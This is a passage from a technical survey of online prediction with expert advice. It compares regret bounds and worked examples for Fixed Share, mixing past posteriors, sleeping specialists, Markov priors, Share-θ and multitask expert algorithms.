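Dropping coordination weakens the bound, which explains the repeated term that had puzzled Bousquet and Warmuth. At each switch, one specialist falls asleep and another wakes up. This is a single random event in a prior over whole sequences, such as Fixed Share's, but a prior over separate specialists treats it as two coinciding events and assigns a probability to each. Since the bound adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, it includes the time of the switch twice.

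For example, in the sequence 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 3, the first switch comes between rounds 2 and 3. The circadian for expert 7 records this switch as the time of waking, through the coefficient α/2 in round 3. The circadian for expert 3 records it as the time of falling asleep, but only in round 6, when expert 3 returns with coefficient α/5. The factor α is for waking in round 6, and 1/5 is for having last been awake in round 2 rather than one of the other possibilities. The prior for expert 3 does not depend on expert 7 having woken in round 3.

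Koolen and colleagues call this the "price of coordination". It does not arise in the example with tables of five-bit strings, because there the data determine which specialists are awake. The prior does not have to assign probabilities to waking times, and splitting the comparator leaves the bound unchanged.

Koolen and van Erven had noticed a related waste of probability in 2010. MPP's coefficients act as probabilities for linking each round to an earlier one, as if to group the rounds that belong to the same expert. But the links are drawn independently, so they can conflict. With α = 0.2 and the uniform-past scheme, rounds 2 and 3 are both linked to round 1 as the previous round in their group with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. No valid grouping allows this, because only one round can come directly after round 1 in its group. The probabilities of all valid groupings therefore add up to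 92%, and the remaining 8% contributes nothing to the bound.

The specialist bound has a lower first term than Bousquet and Warmuth's, m ln(n/m) instead of m ln n. With a thousand experts and a pool of three, the difference is 3 ln 3 = 3.3 nats. Koolen and colleagues present this as a slight improvement for MPP, but with MPP's own prior the second term cancels the gain. The prior must assign a probability to the round in which each of the m specialists was last awake during the run. These rounds are all different, so the m probabilities sum to at most one, and the logarithms of their inverses sum to at least m ln m. For MPP, the 2002 bound is therefore at least as good. The lower first term helps with other priors, such as the two-state Markov chain proposed in the same paper by Koolen and colleagues.

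### Bayes' rule without beliefs about the data

The Bayesian account does not change MPP's predictions, and Bousquet and Warmuth had proved their regret bound without it ten years earlier. Neither that bound nor the specialist theorem assumes anything about how the data are generated.

The prior would be a very strange description of the world. It would mean that one specialist is drawn at the start, and that the outcomes are generated by its expert while it is awake and by the learner's own forecasts while it is asleep. With probability 1/2, the specialist is awake in round 1 and never again. The chance that it is awake at any time after round 100 is about 1%. In a long run, almost all outcomes would therefore come from the learner's own forecasts, which would make learning pointless.

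These odd features don't affect the predictions, because the learner uses only the relative weights of the specialists that are awake. The proof would still work if the factor 1/(t(t + 1)) were replaced by any other distribution for the final awake round that gives every round some probability. Many different priors lead to the same algorithm, so nobody can infer from MPP's behaviour what its user believes.

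Researchers have generally not read the weights as beliefs. Freund and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the posterior should be treated simply as numbers the algorithm uses, and Koolen and de Rooij took a similar view of priors. Balsubramani (2026), in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time*, describes the prior as a decoder for the comparators. An expert with prior probability p has a description of length ln(1/p), which limits the regret against it. In this sense, a prior over circadians is a code for patterns of waking and sleeping, and a good prior assigns short descriptions to patterns likely to be useful.

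Any method that assigns probabilities to outcomes one at a time also assigns a probability to every whole sequence of outcomes, so it can be called a Bayesian mixture with a single component. The 2012 result is informative despite this because its components are simple and the prior over them is fixed before any data arrive. Bousquet and Warmuth had asked for a prior over complete comparison sequences. Koolen and colleagues instead gave a prior over the pieces from which an analyst can assemble such sequences.

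This lets a designer create new algorithms by changing the prior. The designer can choose which patterns of waking to favour, check whether the weights still reduce to a manageable number, and derive the regret bound from the probabilities. Koolen and colleagues used this approach to obtain the Markov prior and a method for learning many tasks at once.

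## A two-state Markov prior and its regret bounds (2012–2021)

In Koolen and colleagues' new prior, an awake specialist falls asleep with probability α after each round, and a sleeping one wakes with probability θ. The algorithm stores two numbers per expert. In 2021, Robinson and Herbster showed that it is equivalent to mixing past posteriors (MPP) with a particular set of coefficients, and they proved a tighter upper bound on its regret.

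### Two weights per expert

Under this prior, each specialist's circadian (its pattern of waking and sleeping) is a Markov chain with two states, awake and asleep. Awake stretches last 1/α rounds on average and sleeping stretches last 1/θ. With α = 0.01 and θ = 0.0025, the averages are 100 and 400 rounds, so a specialist is awake a fifth of the time, which suits a pool of five experts that take turns.

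Over T rounds there are n × 2^T specialists, one for each pair of expert and circadian, so three experts and ten rounds give 3,072. But two specialists that follow the same expert and are in the same state make the same prediction now and are equally likely to be awake or asleep in later rounds. The learner therefore needs only two totals for each expert i: the weight aᵢ of its awake specialists and the weight sᵢ of its sleeping ones.

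Let A be the sum of all the awake weights. The learner predicts with the weights aᵢ/A. After the outcome, Bayes' rule redistributes A among the awake specialists and leaves the sleepers alone. If expert i's share of the awake weight is now wᵢ′, the random changes of state give

new aᵢ = (1 − α) A wᵢ′ + θ sᵢ

new sᵢ = α A wᵢ′ + (1 − θ) sᵢ

When an expert stops predicting well, Bayes' rule quickly removes its awake weight. The rule does not change the expert's sleeping weight sᵢ, which shrinks by a fraction θ per round, only as specialists wake up.

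The regret bound comes from multiplying the prior probabilities of the m circadians that make up the comparison sequence. Koolen and colleagues start each specialist awake with probability 1/m and set α = k/(T − 1) and θ = k/((m − 1)(T − 1)). The bound is then

regret ≤ m ln(n/m) + h(m, 1) + h(T − 1, k) + h((m − 1)(T − 1), k)

where h(N, j) = N H(j/N), with H the binary entropy, is enough nats to specify which j of N possible events happen. The first term is for identifying the experts, and the second is for which of the m specialists is awake in round 1. In each of the T − 1 gaps between rounds, one specialist could fall asleep and m − 1 could wake up. Each of these two events happens k times in total, which gives the last two terms. They are the two payments per switch that Koolen and colleagues attribute to the lack of coordination between specialists.

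### The same algorithm with a memory vector

The update becomes simpler if the weight that falls asleep in each round equals the weight that wakes up. This happens when specialists start awake with probability θ/(α + θ), which is 1/m for the rates above. The awake total A and the sleeping total S then never change, and αA = θS. Writing w for the experts' shares of the awake weight and v for their shares of the sleeping weight, and dividing the two updates by A and S, gives

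w(t + 1) = (1 − α) w′(t) + α v(t)

v(t + 1) = (1 − θ) v(t) + θ w′(t)

Both w and v start at 1/n for every expert, and w′(t) is the posterior after round t. Robinson and Herbster call this form Share-θ. The learner predicts with w and uses v, a slowly moving average of past posteriors, as its memory. Share-θ redistributes the fraction α of the weight according to v, rather than equally among all experts as Fixed Share does.

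An example with three experts, A, B and C, shows how the memory works. Let α = θ = 0.1, which is unrealistically high but makes the changes visible within a few rounds. The currently good expert assigns probability 0.9 to the outcome, and the other two assign it 0.1. A is good in rounds 1 to 3, B in rounds 4 to 7, and A again from round 8.

In round 1 all weights are 1/3, and Bayes' rule raises A's weight to 0.818. A's next weight in w is 0.9 × 0.818 + 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.770, and in v it is 0.9 × 0.333 + 0.1 × 0.818 = 0.382. Repeating these steps gives the following weights at the start of each round.

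| Round | Good expert | w: A | w: B | w: C | v: A | v: B | v: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | A | 0.770 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.382 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 3 | A | 0.909 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.440 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 4 | B | 0.934 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.495 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| 5 | B | 0.715 | 0.236 | 0.049 | 0.520 | 0.251 | 0.230 |
| 6 | B | 0.275 | 0.687 | 0.038 | 0.492 | 0.299 | 0.208 |
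| 7 | B | 0.087 | 0.887 | 0.026 | 0.447 | 0.364 | 0.188 |
| 8 | A | 0.054 | 0.924 | 0.022 | 0.404 | 0.427 | 0.170 |
| 9 | A | 0.348 | 0.622 | 0.031 | 0.398 | 0.448 | 0.154 |
| 10 | A | 0.784 | 0.193 | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.140 |

While B is good, A's weight in w falls from 0.934 to 0.054, but its weight in v falls only from 0.495 to 0.404. When A returns in round 8, most of its 0.054 comes from the memory (0.1 × 0.447 = 0.045). C, which has never been good, has only 0.022. Fixed Share with the same α would give the two nearly equal weights, 0.040 for A and 0.038 for C.

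After its first good round, A has a posterior weight of 34%. If C had become good in round 8 instead, C's weight would have reached only 17%. Under Fixed Share, the weights would be 27% for A and 26% for C. Even with three experts, memory speeds up the return to an old expert and slows down the discovery of a new one.

### Coefficients that decay geometrically

Substituting the formula for v into itself, round after round, turns v into a weighted sum of all the earlier posteriors. The update for w is therefore an MPP update with these coefficients:

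| Posterior | Coefficient in the weights for round t + 1 |
|---|---|
| Latest, after round t | 1 − α |
| After an earlier round q ≥ 1 | αθ(1 − θ)^(t − q − 1) |
| Starting weights | α(1 − θ)^(t − 1) |

The 2012 paper presented the Markov prior as an alternative to MPP's own prior, but nobody knew which mixing coefficients it corresponded to. They can also be read directly from the chain. In the Bayesian account of MPP, each coefficient is the probability that a specialist awake now was last awake in a given earlier round. A stationary two-state chain has the same transition probabilities backwards as forwards. A specialist that is awake now was therefore asleep in the previous round with probability α. If it was asleep in a given round, then in the round before that it was asleep with probability 1 − θ and awake with probability θ.

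Geometric decay takes little computation, because one multiplication by 1 − θ ages every stored posterior at once. The learner keeps only the 2n numbers in w and v, while even the approximate form of Bousquet and Warmuth's decaying-past scheme needs more memory. The 2021 paper's main advance was its bound. The uniform-past scheme and the 2012 algorithm already took time linear in n per round, although Assos and colleagues credit the 2021 paper with that improvement.

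The starting weights also get more of the shared weight than in the 2002 schemes, at least early in a run. With θ = 0.00225, they get 10.5% of it after 1,000 rounds, compared with 0.1% under the uniform scheme and 0.013% under the basic decaying one. This helps the learner find experts that have not led before. By round 4,000, their share has fallen to about 0.01%, so an expert that first becomes good late in the run is harder to find.

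### Paying twice only for returns

Robinson and Herbster's proof follows the weight of the comparison sequence's current expert, as the proofs for Fixed Share and MPP do. Four simple inequalities are enough. Each weight in w(t + 1) is at least (1 − α) times the latest posterior weight and at least α times the weight in v. Each weight in v(t + 1) is at least (1 − θ) times its previous value and at least θ times the latest posterior weight. They limit what each kind of event can add to the regret:

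| Event | Largest addition to the regret |
|---|---|
| The comparison sequence keeps its expert for another round | ln(1/(1 − α)) |
| A pool member stays idle for another round | ln(1/(1 − θ)) |
| The sequence switches to an expert for the first time | ln(n/α) |
| The sequence returns to an earlier expert | ln(1/α) + ln(1/θ) |

The last row has no ln n because the proof resumes from the weight that the expert had at the end of its previous segment. A fraction θ of that weight went into v at the time and has since shrunk by a factor of 1 − θ per round. Of the k switches, m − 1 go to new experts and k − m + 1 are returns. With α = k/(T − 1) and θ = (k − m + 1)/((m − 1)(T − 2)), and with h as in the 2012 bound, the sum is

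regret ≤ m ln n + h(T − 1, k) + h((m − 1)(T − 2), k − m + 1)

As before, a mixable loss multiplies the whole bound by c.

In the sequence 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 3, there are two switches, and the 2012 bound includes four changes of state. Expert 3's specialist falls asleep after round 2 and wakes in round 6, while expert 7's wakes in round 3 and falls asleep after round 5. The 2021 proof needs only three of these changes. The time when expert 7's specialist falls asleep is irrelevant because expert 7 never returns, so the learner never has to recover its weight.

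Every pool member except the one in charge at the end finishes its last segment before round T. The older proof includes a term for each of these m − 1 endings because it evaluates the probability of each circadian over the whole run. With the same rates and the chain in balance, the newer bound is lower by exactly (m − 1) ln(1/α). Robinson and Herbster summarize this as "we pay to remember but not to learn". Since the two algorithms are the same, the improvement comes from a better analysis and a slightly smaller θ.

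The smaller θ matters most when few switches return to an earlier expert. If every switch goes to a new expert, then m = k + 1 and the best θ is zero. The memory v then stays at 1/n for every expert, so the algorithm and its bound reduce to those of Fixed Share. The 2012 tuning still sets θ above zero in this case, so the learner keeps favouring old experts that never return.

### The bounds compared

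Robinson and Herbster compare the bounds for 500,000 experts, 4,000 rounds and 40 switches. The table gives the bounds in nats for log loss and uses the simplified form of the 2002 bound for the decaying-past scheme.

| Pool size m | Counting target | Fixed Share | MPP, decaying past (2002) | Markov prior (2012) | Share-θ (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 339 | 762 | 619 | 564 | 545 |
| 30 | 666 | 762 | 1,026 | 879 | 731 |
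| 41 | 759 | 762 | 1,183 | 986 | 762 |

The counting target here counts each comparison sequence only once, unlike the usual product formula. This makes no visible difference with a pool of five, but for the other two rows the formula would give 678 and 796, and 796 is higher than Fixed Share's bound.

With a pool of five experts, 36 of the 40 switches are returns, and every bound for a learner with memory is well below Fixed Share's. With a pool of 30, only 11 switches are returns, and the 2002 and 2012 bounds are higher than Fixed Share's because they include a second term for all 40 switches. The 2002 bound is lower than Fixed Share's for pools of up to 12 experts, and the 2012 bound for pools of up to 19. The 2021 bound is lower for every pool of up to 40, though by only 0.2 nats at 40.

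The very large number of experts is important for this result. At each return, memory replaces the ln n for finding an expert with a term that averages about

ln((m − 1)(T − 2)/(k − m + 1)) + 1

so it lowers the bound only if n is large enough. With a pool of five, this term is 7.1 nats and n has to exceed about 1,200. With a pool of 40 and a single return, it is 13.0 nats and n has to exceed about 424,000. If there were only a thousand experts, the 2021 bound for a pool of five would be 514 nats, slightly above Fixed Share's 507. A learner could then set θ to zero and have Fixed Share's guarantee.

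All these comparisons assume rates chosen with T, k and m known in advance. Koolen and colleagues also gave rates that change over time and can be set without knowing any of these numbers, but the resulting bound is somewhat higher.

### Raising only the weights that are too low

The proof uses the sharing step only to keep weights from falling too far. A learner could therefore enforce the minimum weights directly and otherwise change the posterior as little as possible. Bousquet and Warmuth suggested this in 2002, following earlier work in which Herbster and Warmuth used the same minimum for every expert. Robinson and Herbster developed it into an efficient algorithm, PoDS-θ (projection onto dynamic sets).

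The algorithm stores a minimum bᵢ for each expert, starting at α/n. After each round it updates the minimums by

b(t + 1) = (1 − θ) b(t) + θα w′(t)

so they always sum to α, and experts that have done well before get higher ones. Among all the weights that respect the minimums, the learner chooses those with the smallest relative entropy to the posterior. This is the projection. It sets some weights to their minimums and multiplies all the others by a common factor, which makes room for the increases.

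Suppose the posterior weights of three experts are 96%, 3.05% and 0.95%, and their minimums are 4%, 3% and 3%. The learner first raises the third weight to 3%. Multiplying the other two by 0.979 would keep the sum at 100%, but it would push the second down to 2.99%, below its minimum. The learner therefore sets the second weight to 3% as well, and the first gets the remaining 94%.

With many experts, such knock-on effects make it harder to see which weights to set to their minimums. They are always the ones with the lowest ratios of weight to minimum, so the learner could find the cut-off by sorting the n experts by this ratio, which takes time proportional to n log n. Robinson and Herbster's method avoids sorting. It checks which side of the median ratio the cut-off lies on, discards the other half of the experts and repeats. The total time is roughly proportional to n + n/2 + n/4 + …, which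 is less than 2n.

The regret bound is the same as for Share-θ, with the minimums taking the place of αv in the proof. Because the minimums sum to only α, the common factor is never below 1 − α, so an expert that keeps its lead loses no more weight than it could under sharing.

The projection changes the weights less than sharing does. This matters in portfolio selection, where each expert is a stock and its weight is the fraction of the investor's money in that stock. The day's price changes turn the old weights into the posterior without any trading. The second step, sharing or projection, requires the investor to buy and sell, and brokers may charge in proportion to the amount traded.

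In the example, the projection moves 2.05% of the portfolio. With α = 0.1, sharing would turn the same posterior into 90.4%, 5.7% and 3.9%, which moves 5.6%. Robinson and Herbster prove that the projection always moves less when both updates start from the same posterior, the minimums equal αv, and the posterior differs from v. The projection raises a weight only if it is below αvᵢ, and then only to that level, so it requires no trade if no weight is below its minimum. Sharing raises every weight that is below vᵢ, and raises each one further than the projection would.

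The theorem covers a single update. Over a run, the two algorithms' weights and minimums diverge, so the theorem does not prove that the projection trades less in total. The regret bound also leaves out trading costs, and Robinson and Herbster report no simulations. In a preprint of their paper, they asked whether the projection has a Bayesian interpretation, as sharing does.

### How close the bounds are to optimal

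Robinson and Herbster write that a gap remains between the best bound for an efficient algorithm and the counting target. In October 2026, Assos and colleagues wrote in their abstract that Bousquet and Warmuth's 2002 algorithm already had optimal regret, matching the information-theoretic limit. Both statements can be true because, as Assos and colleagues explain in their introduction, the match holds only up to loss-dependent constants and additional logarithmic terms. By that standard, a bound of 619 nats can count as optimal against a target of 339, since it is less than twice as large. Robinson and Herbster compare the bounds term by term, which shows a considerable difference.

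With a pool of five, the 2021 bound is 206 nats above the target, and nearly all of this gap comes from the 36 returns. Identifying one of the four other experts in the pool takes ln 4 = 1.4 nats, but the bound includes 7.1 nats for each return, mostly for locating the expert's previous segment. The gap is therefore largest when most switches are returns. With a pool of 41 and no returns, it is less than three nats.

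As with the 2002 bounds, the actual loss can be much lower, because the proof uses only the last posterior of an expert's previous segment, which has the small coefficient θ in v. Suppose five experts take turns of 100 rounds each, with θ = 0.00225 and a clear leader at all times. When the first expert returns after 400 idle rounds, it has about 8% of v. Recovering it then adds about 2.5 nats to the regret, compared with 7.0 in the proof, on top of the ln(1/α) that every switch requires. The learner would still lose more than the 1.4 nats needed to identify the expert, but the 206-nat gap would be much smaller on data like these.

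## Experts that learn, and many tasks at once (2010–2020)

Every algorithm so far takes the experts' predictions as given. But many experts are themselves learning algorithms, whose predictions depend on the data they have seen. When such an expert returns after a long absence, it may have learned from every round in the meantime, or only from the rounds in which the comparison sequence used it. Koolen and van Erven pointed out in 2010 that Freund's problem does not specify which, and that mixing past posteriors (MPP) solves only the version in which experts learn from every round.

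### One expert, two patterns

Their example is a block of ones, then a block of zeros, then another block of ones. Suppose each block lasts 20 rounds and the expert uses Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 the probability (ones seen + 1)/(rounds seen + 2). After the first block this probability is 21/22, or 0.955. If the expert also learns from the zeros, the probability falls back to 0.5 by the end of the second block, so the expert starts the third block with the same prediction it made at the start of the first.

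| What the expert learns from | Probability of a 1 at the start of the third block | Total loss over 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 0.500 | 40.1 |
| The current block only | 0.500 | 9.1 |
| The ones and the zeros separately | 0.955 | 6.8 |

A forecaster who gave every outcome probability one half would lose 41.6 nats, so learning from all rounds is almost useless here. Learning from all rounds works better when the data follow one pattern throughout and the experts learn it at different speeds. In that case, a simple model may predict best early on and a complex one later, and both should train on all rounds.

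In the other case, the learner needs the predictions an expert would have made if it had seen only some of the rounds, and these can't be worked out from the expert's actual predictions. Koolen and van Erven therefore require each expert to be a hidden Markov model whose states determine how it weights a set of simpler experts. Many learning algorithms have this form, including Bayes' rule and Fixed Share, but Variable Share does not.

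### Freezing and sleeping

An expert that ignores some rounds can treat the gap in two ways. Under freezing, its internal state stays exactly as it was, and it continues as if the gap had not happened. Koolen and van Erven compare this to an e-mail conversation, which resumes where it stopped however much other mail arrives in between. Under sleeping, the expert sees no outcomes during the gap but knows that time is passing, so its state keeps changing. Their comparison is a television programme that goes on while the viewer watches another channel. (Unlike with sleeping specialists, the word here describes what happens to an expert's internal state.)

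A simplified version of their slot-machine example shows the difference. A machine is either hot and pays out half the time, or cold and never pays out. After each round it changes state with probability 0.1. A gambler's last play paid out, so the machine was certainly hot. The gambler then spends ten rounds at another machine, which pays nothing, and comes back.

| What the gambler's model does with the ten rounds | Probability that the first machine is hot | Probability of a payout |
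|---|---|---|
| Learns from them | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Freezes | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Sleeps | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Learning from the ten rounds is a mistake, because they came from a different machine. Freezing is right if the first machine stood idle, and sleeping is right if other people kept playing it. For Laplace's rule, freezing and sleeping are the same, because the frequency it estimates does not change by itself.

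### Evolving past posteriors

Koolen and van Erven's algorithm, evolving past posteriors (EPP), applies MPP's mixing step to an expert's hidden states. In each round the learner mixes the stored posteriors over these states, predicts, applies Bayes' rule to the outcome, and moves the updated posterior one step forward using the expert's transition probabilities. The sleeping version also moves every stored posterior forward one step, while the freezing version leaves them unchanged.

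The comparator runs a separate copy of the expert on each subsequence of rounds. The learner's loss exceeds the comparator's by at most Σₜ ln(1/βₜ(qₜ)), the same sum of logarithms as in MPP's bound. If the learner must also choose among n such experts for each of m subsequences, the bound grows by m ln n. The example with ones and zeros has one expert, and the comparator switches twice. With the uniform-past scheme and α = 2/59, the sum is 15.4 nats, so the learner's total loss is at most 22.2 nats, compared with 40.1 for the expert that learns from all rounds.

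Under the uniform scheme, sleeping is as fast as running the expert on its own, because the learner can move the average of the past posteriors forward directly. Freezing is equally fast if the expert has a finite number of states, but it can be up to T times slower if the expert has infinitely many. The approximate decaying-past scheme multiplies the time by a further factor of about ln T.

Sleeping is equivalent to running MPP with one expert for every path through the hidden states, but freezing cannot be translated into MPP this way. Suppose an expert follows adviser a in its first round and adviser b from then on. In round 2, the freezing learner mixes a new copy, which follows a, with the old copy, which follows b, in proportions set by the mixing coefficients. Under MPP, every expert would have to follow a in round 1, so the first outcome would leave their weights unchanged. Mixing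 the weights from before and after that outcome would then give the same prediction in round 2, whatever the coefficients.

Restarting an expert can give a better bound than remembering what it has learned. In the same example, Fixed Share with a restarted expert has a bound of 17.9 nats, lower than EPP's 22.2, because relearning a frequency adds less to the bound than locating an earlier posterior. Koolen and van Erven note that under the uniform scheme, the amount each switch adds to the bound keeps growing with the length of the run, while restarting an expert in Fixed Share can add only a fixed amount. If the expert has finitely many states, the loss from relearning is also limited, so Fixed Share has the better guarantee on long enough runs.

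Restarting experts is generally slow because the learner has to keep a copy of each expert for every possible starting round. A companion paper by Koolen and van Erven (2010), *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, reports a slowdown by a factor of T and shows that hidden Markov models avoid it.

### Storing copies of a trained model

Relearning takes much longer for a neural network, which usually cannot be written as a small hidden Markov model. *The Forget-me-not Process* (Milan, Veness and colleagues, 2016) instead stores copies of a model saved after training on earlier segments, and reuses them. The method works with any model that assigns probabilities to outcomes and can learn as it goes.

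The Forget-me-not Process builds on Partition Tree Weighting, an algorithm that restarts a model from scratch at possible change points. Partition Tree Weighting considers the whole run as one segment, then its halves, quarters and so on, and gives each piece an even chance of being split further. The Forget-me-not Process starts each segment with half the weight on an untrained model and divides the other half equally among stored copies trained on earlier segments. When a segment ends, the learner takes whichever copy predicted it best, trains that copy on the segment and adds the result to the store.

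Choosing only the best copy is a shortcut that keeps the store from doubling with each segment. If every copy could either learn from a segment or ignore it, the store would hold over a million models after 20 segments. Even with the shortcut, the total time grows slightly faster than T², so Milan and colleagues also limit the size of the store and avoid adding near-duplicates.

With a store of 15 models, including the untrained one, choosing the right copy adds at most ln 2 + ln 14 = 3.3 nats per segment. However, the algorithm may have to assemble one real segment from several pieces of its tree and choose a copy for each piece. Milan and colleagues' regret bound is no tighter when tasks return than when they do not, so the evidence that memory helps comes from their experiments.

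In the first experiment, an opponent repeatedly picks one of seven biased coins and flips it about 200 times, without telling the learner which coin it is. The learner models the coins with a simple frequency estimator. The second experiment uses images of handwritten digits, in runs of about 300 images of the same digit, and the learner models them with a neural network.

| Method | Coins: regret over 5,000 flips (nats) | Digits: loss per image (nats) |
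|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 783.9 | 94.1 |
| With restarts | 157.2 | 94.1 |
| With restarts and stored copies | 148.4 | 86.1 |
| Told the task, with the right model for each | 0 | 82.8 |

Restarts provide nearly all the improvement for the coins. Over 200 flips, a new estimator typically loses only about three nats more than someone who knows the coin's bias, so a stored copy can save very little. The network learns too slowly for restarts to help, but stored copies close about 70% of the gap to a set of models trained separately for each digit.

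Milan and colleagues also ran the method on frames from 45 Atari games in random order. They report that it quickly learned a separate model for each game, but they base this on a video and give no scores. A stored copy can also contain what it learned from a segment that mixed two tasks, a problem that later work on noisy data examines.

### Experts that arrive during the run

Another way to use newly trained models is to add them as new experts. Mourtada and Maillard adapted both Fixed Share and the two-state Markov prior for a growing set of experts. If Fixed Share treated new experts as specialists that slept until they arrived, the sharing step would keep changing their weights before then, so the algorithm would have to store weights for a possibly unlimited number of future experts.

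Their alternative, the "muting trick", is a prior that gives probability zero to any sequence that uses an expert before it arrives. The learner does not need to know in advance which experts will arrive, because it can set the chain's transition probabilities one round at a time.

When the Fixed Share version uses a switching rate of 1/t in round t, switching to an expert in the round it arrives adds at most ln T to the regret bound, plus the logarithm of the number of experts arriving in that round. Switching to an older expert adds a further ln T, because no arrival marks when the switch happens.

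The version with memory stores an awake and a sleeping weight for each expert, as in Koolen and colleagues' Markov algorithm. Half of a newcomer's weight starts awake. If at most N experts arrive in any round, and the learner sets both the switching rate and the waking rate to 1/t, then under log loss

regret ≤ m ln(2N/m) + 2(m + k) ln T

for every pool size m, number of switches k and length T, none of which the learner has to know. If one expert arrives in each of 10,000 rounds and the comparison sequence makes ten switches among three of them, the bound is 238 nats. The 2012 bound would be 191 nats if all 10,000 experts were present from the start and the learner knew T, k and m. Time and memory per round are proportional to the number of experts that have arrived so far.

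### Many tasks, few experts

A learner may also face several prediction problems at once, such as forecasting sales in 100 shops. *Multitask Learning with Expert Advice* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Rakhlin, 2007) studied the case in which a small group of experts includes a good one for each task. Before each round, the learner finds out which of J tasks the round belongs to. The comparator assigns one expert to each task, with at most m different experts in total.

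Running a separate learner for each of J tasks with n experts gives a regret bound of J ln n, which is 691 nats for 100 tasks and a thousand experts. If a pool of m experts is enough for all the tasks, counting the possible pools and the ways to assign their experts to tasks gives a much lower target of ln C(n, m) + J ln m, which is 129 nats for a pool of three. As in Freund's problem, the exact Bayesian mixture over these assignments is NP-hard to compute.

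Abernethy and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that comes close to the target when each task finishes before the next begins. Koolen and colleagues describe it as a reduction to MPP, with regret at most m ln(n/m) + B ln m, where B is the number of unbroken stretches of rounds from a single task.

The reduction works poorly when tasks alternate, because it turns all the tasks into one sequence, so every change of task is a possible switch of expert. MPP records which experts have done well, but not on which task. After every change it has to choose again from the pool, which adds ln m to the bound, even when it returns to a task it has already solved. For the 100 tasks, if the task changes in every one of 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 11,000 nats, far worse than the 691 for separate learners. For tasks in arbitrary order, Abernethy and colleagues offered only an approximate method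 based on random sampling.

### Specialists for sets of tasks

Koolen and colleagues removed the dependence on B in the second half of their 2012 paper. Each of their new specialists pairs an expert with a set of tasks and is awake whenever the current task belongs to its set. Under the prior, the expert is uniformly distributed and each task belongs to the set independently with probability σ.

In the comparator, every task belongs to exactly one of the m specialists. Multiplying their prior probabilities therefore gives J factors of σ and (m − 1)J factors of 1 − σ, and the best choice is σ = 1/m. The regret bound for specialists then becomes

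regret ≤ m ln(n/m) + J m H(1/m)

where H is again the binary entropy. The second term is at most J(ln m + 1). For a thousand experts, 100 tasks and a pool of three, the bound is 208 nats, in whatever order the tasks arrive and however long they last.

There are n × 2^J specialists, but the learner needs only one number fᵢ(j) for each expert i and task j. It starts at σ/(1 − σ). In a round of task j, the learner gives expert i a weight proportional to

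fᵢ(j) × Π (1 + fᵢ(l))

where the product runs over all the other tasks l. After the outcome it multiplies fᵢ(j) by pᵢ/p, the probability that expert i gave to the outcome divided by the learner's own. The numbers for the other tasks stay the same. By also storing the full product for each expert, the learner keeps the time per round proportional to n.

The first factor reflects how well the expert has done on the current task, and the product carries over what the learner has found out from the other tasks. Every term in the product is at least 1, so an expert that fails on one task remains available for the rest.

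Suppose there are a thousand experts and σ = 1/3, so every fᵢ(j) starts at 0.5. If expert A is clearly the best on the first task, its number for that task rises to nearly 500 and the other experts' numbers fall to nearly zero. On a new task, A's product is about 501 times as large as any other expert's, which gives A a third of the weight. If A is also the best on this task, finding it adds 1.1 nats instead of 6.9.

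If m is unknown, the learner can set σ = 1/J. The second term of the bound then becomes J ln J + m, and the total for the same example is 481 nats, still well below the 691 for separate learners.

### Switching within each task

These specialists assume that each task has one best expert throughout. In *Online Multitask Learning with Long-Term Memory*, Herbster, Pasteris and Tse (2020) let the best expert change within a task as well. They give the example of a team of drones cleaning up toxic waste. Each drone has its own stream of sensor data, and one drone may later meet conditions that another has already met.

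Their algorithm combines the two from 2012. It stores a global weight gᵢ for each expert, which measures confidence that the expert belongs to the pool, and a local weight wᵢ for each expert and task, which measures confidence that a pool member is the right one for that task now. The learner predicts with weights proportional to gᵢwᵢ. Under log loss, it then computes wᵢ′ = wᵢpᵢ/p and updates

new gᵢ = gᵢ (1 − wᵢ + wᵢ′)

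new wᵢ = ((1 − α) wᵢ′ + θ (1 − wᵢ)) / (1 − wᵢ + wᵢ′)

Here α and θ are the probabilities of falling asleep and waking up, as in the Markov prior. In each round the learner updates only the global weights and the current task's local weights, which takes time proportional to n, but it stores n local weights for every task.

With k now counting the switches in all the tasks together, and h(N, j) = N H(j/N) as before, the log-loss bound is

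regret ≤ m ln(n/m) + J m H(1/m) + h(T − J, k) + h((m − 1)(T − J), k)

With one task, this is the 2012 bound for the Markov prior, and with no switches, it is the bound for sets of tasks. Each switch still appears in two terms, so sharing experts across tasks again helps most when there are many experts. For ten tasks, 10,000 rounds in total, 40 switches and a pool of three experts, the bound with a thousand experts is 586 nats, compared with 606 for separate Fixed Share learners. With a million experts, the bounds are 607 and 952 nats.

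Herbster and colleagues state their main theorem for yes-or-no predictions, with the number of mistakes as the loss. The learner picks an expert at random according to the weights, and its expected regret is at most √(2CT), where C is the log-loss bound above. In the example with a thousand experts, this bound is about 3,400 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds, so the guarantee is of little use until the run is much longer.

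Herbster and colleagues also replaced the finite list of experts with an infinite class of functions defined by a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs. This gave the first efficient switching algorithm with long-term memory and a regret bound for such a class. The bound includes the complexity of each function in the pool only once, up to a factor that grows with ln T, however often the function returns. But the time for round t grows as t³. The switching part of the bound also grows in proportion to m, whereas with an exponential-time method it would grow only as ln m. They proved a lower bound that leaves this gap open. Both of their algorithms need estimates of m and k in advance.

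## Memory built from ordinary switching algorithms, and bandit feedback (2014–2019)

For bounded losses such as the number of mistakes, worst-case guarantees are much weaker than under log loss. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a bound for Fixed Share that holds for any losses between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with a thousand experts, 10,000 rounds and ten switches, this bound is about 900, compared with 155 under log loss.

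A learner tuned for the worst case can also do badly on easy data. Suppose one of a thousand experts beats all the others by 0.2 in every round. The learning rate that gives exponential weights its √T guarantee over 10,000 rounds is 0.074. With it, the learner loses about 93 more than the best expert before nearly all its weight has moved to that expert. Over a million rounds, the recommended rate is ten times lower, so the learner loses about 930 more, although the data are no harder.

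### The open problem of 2014

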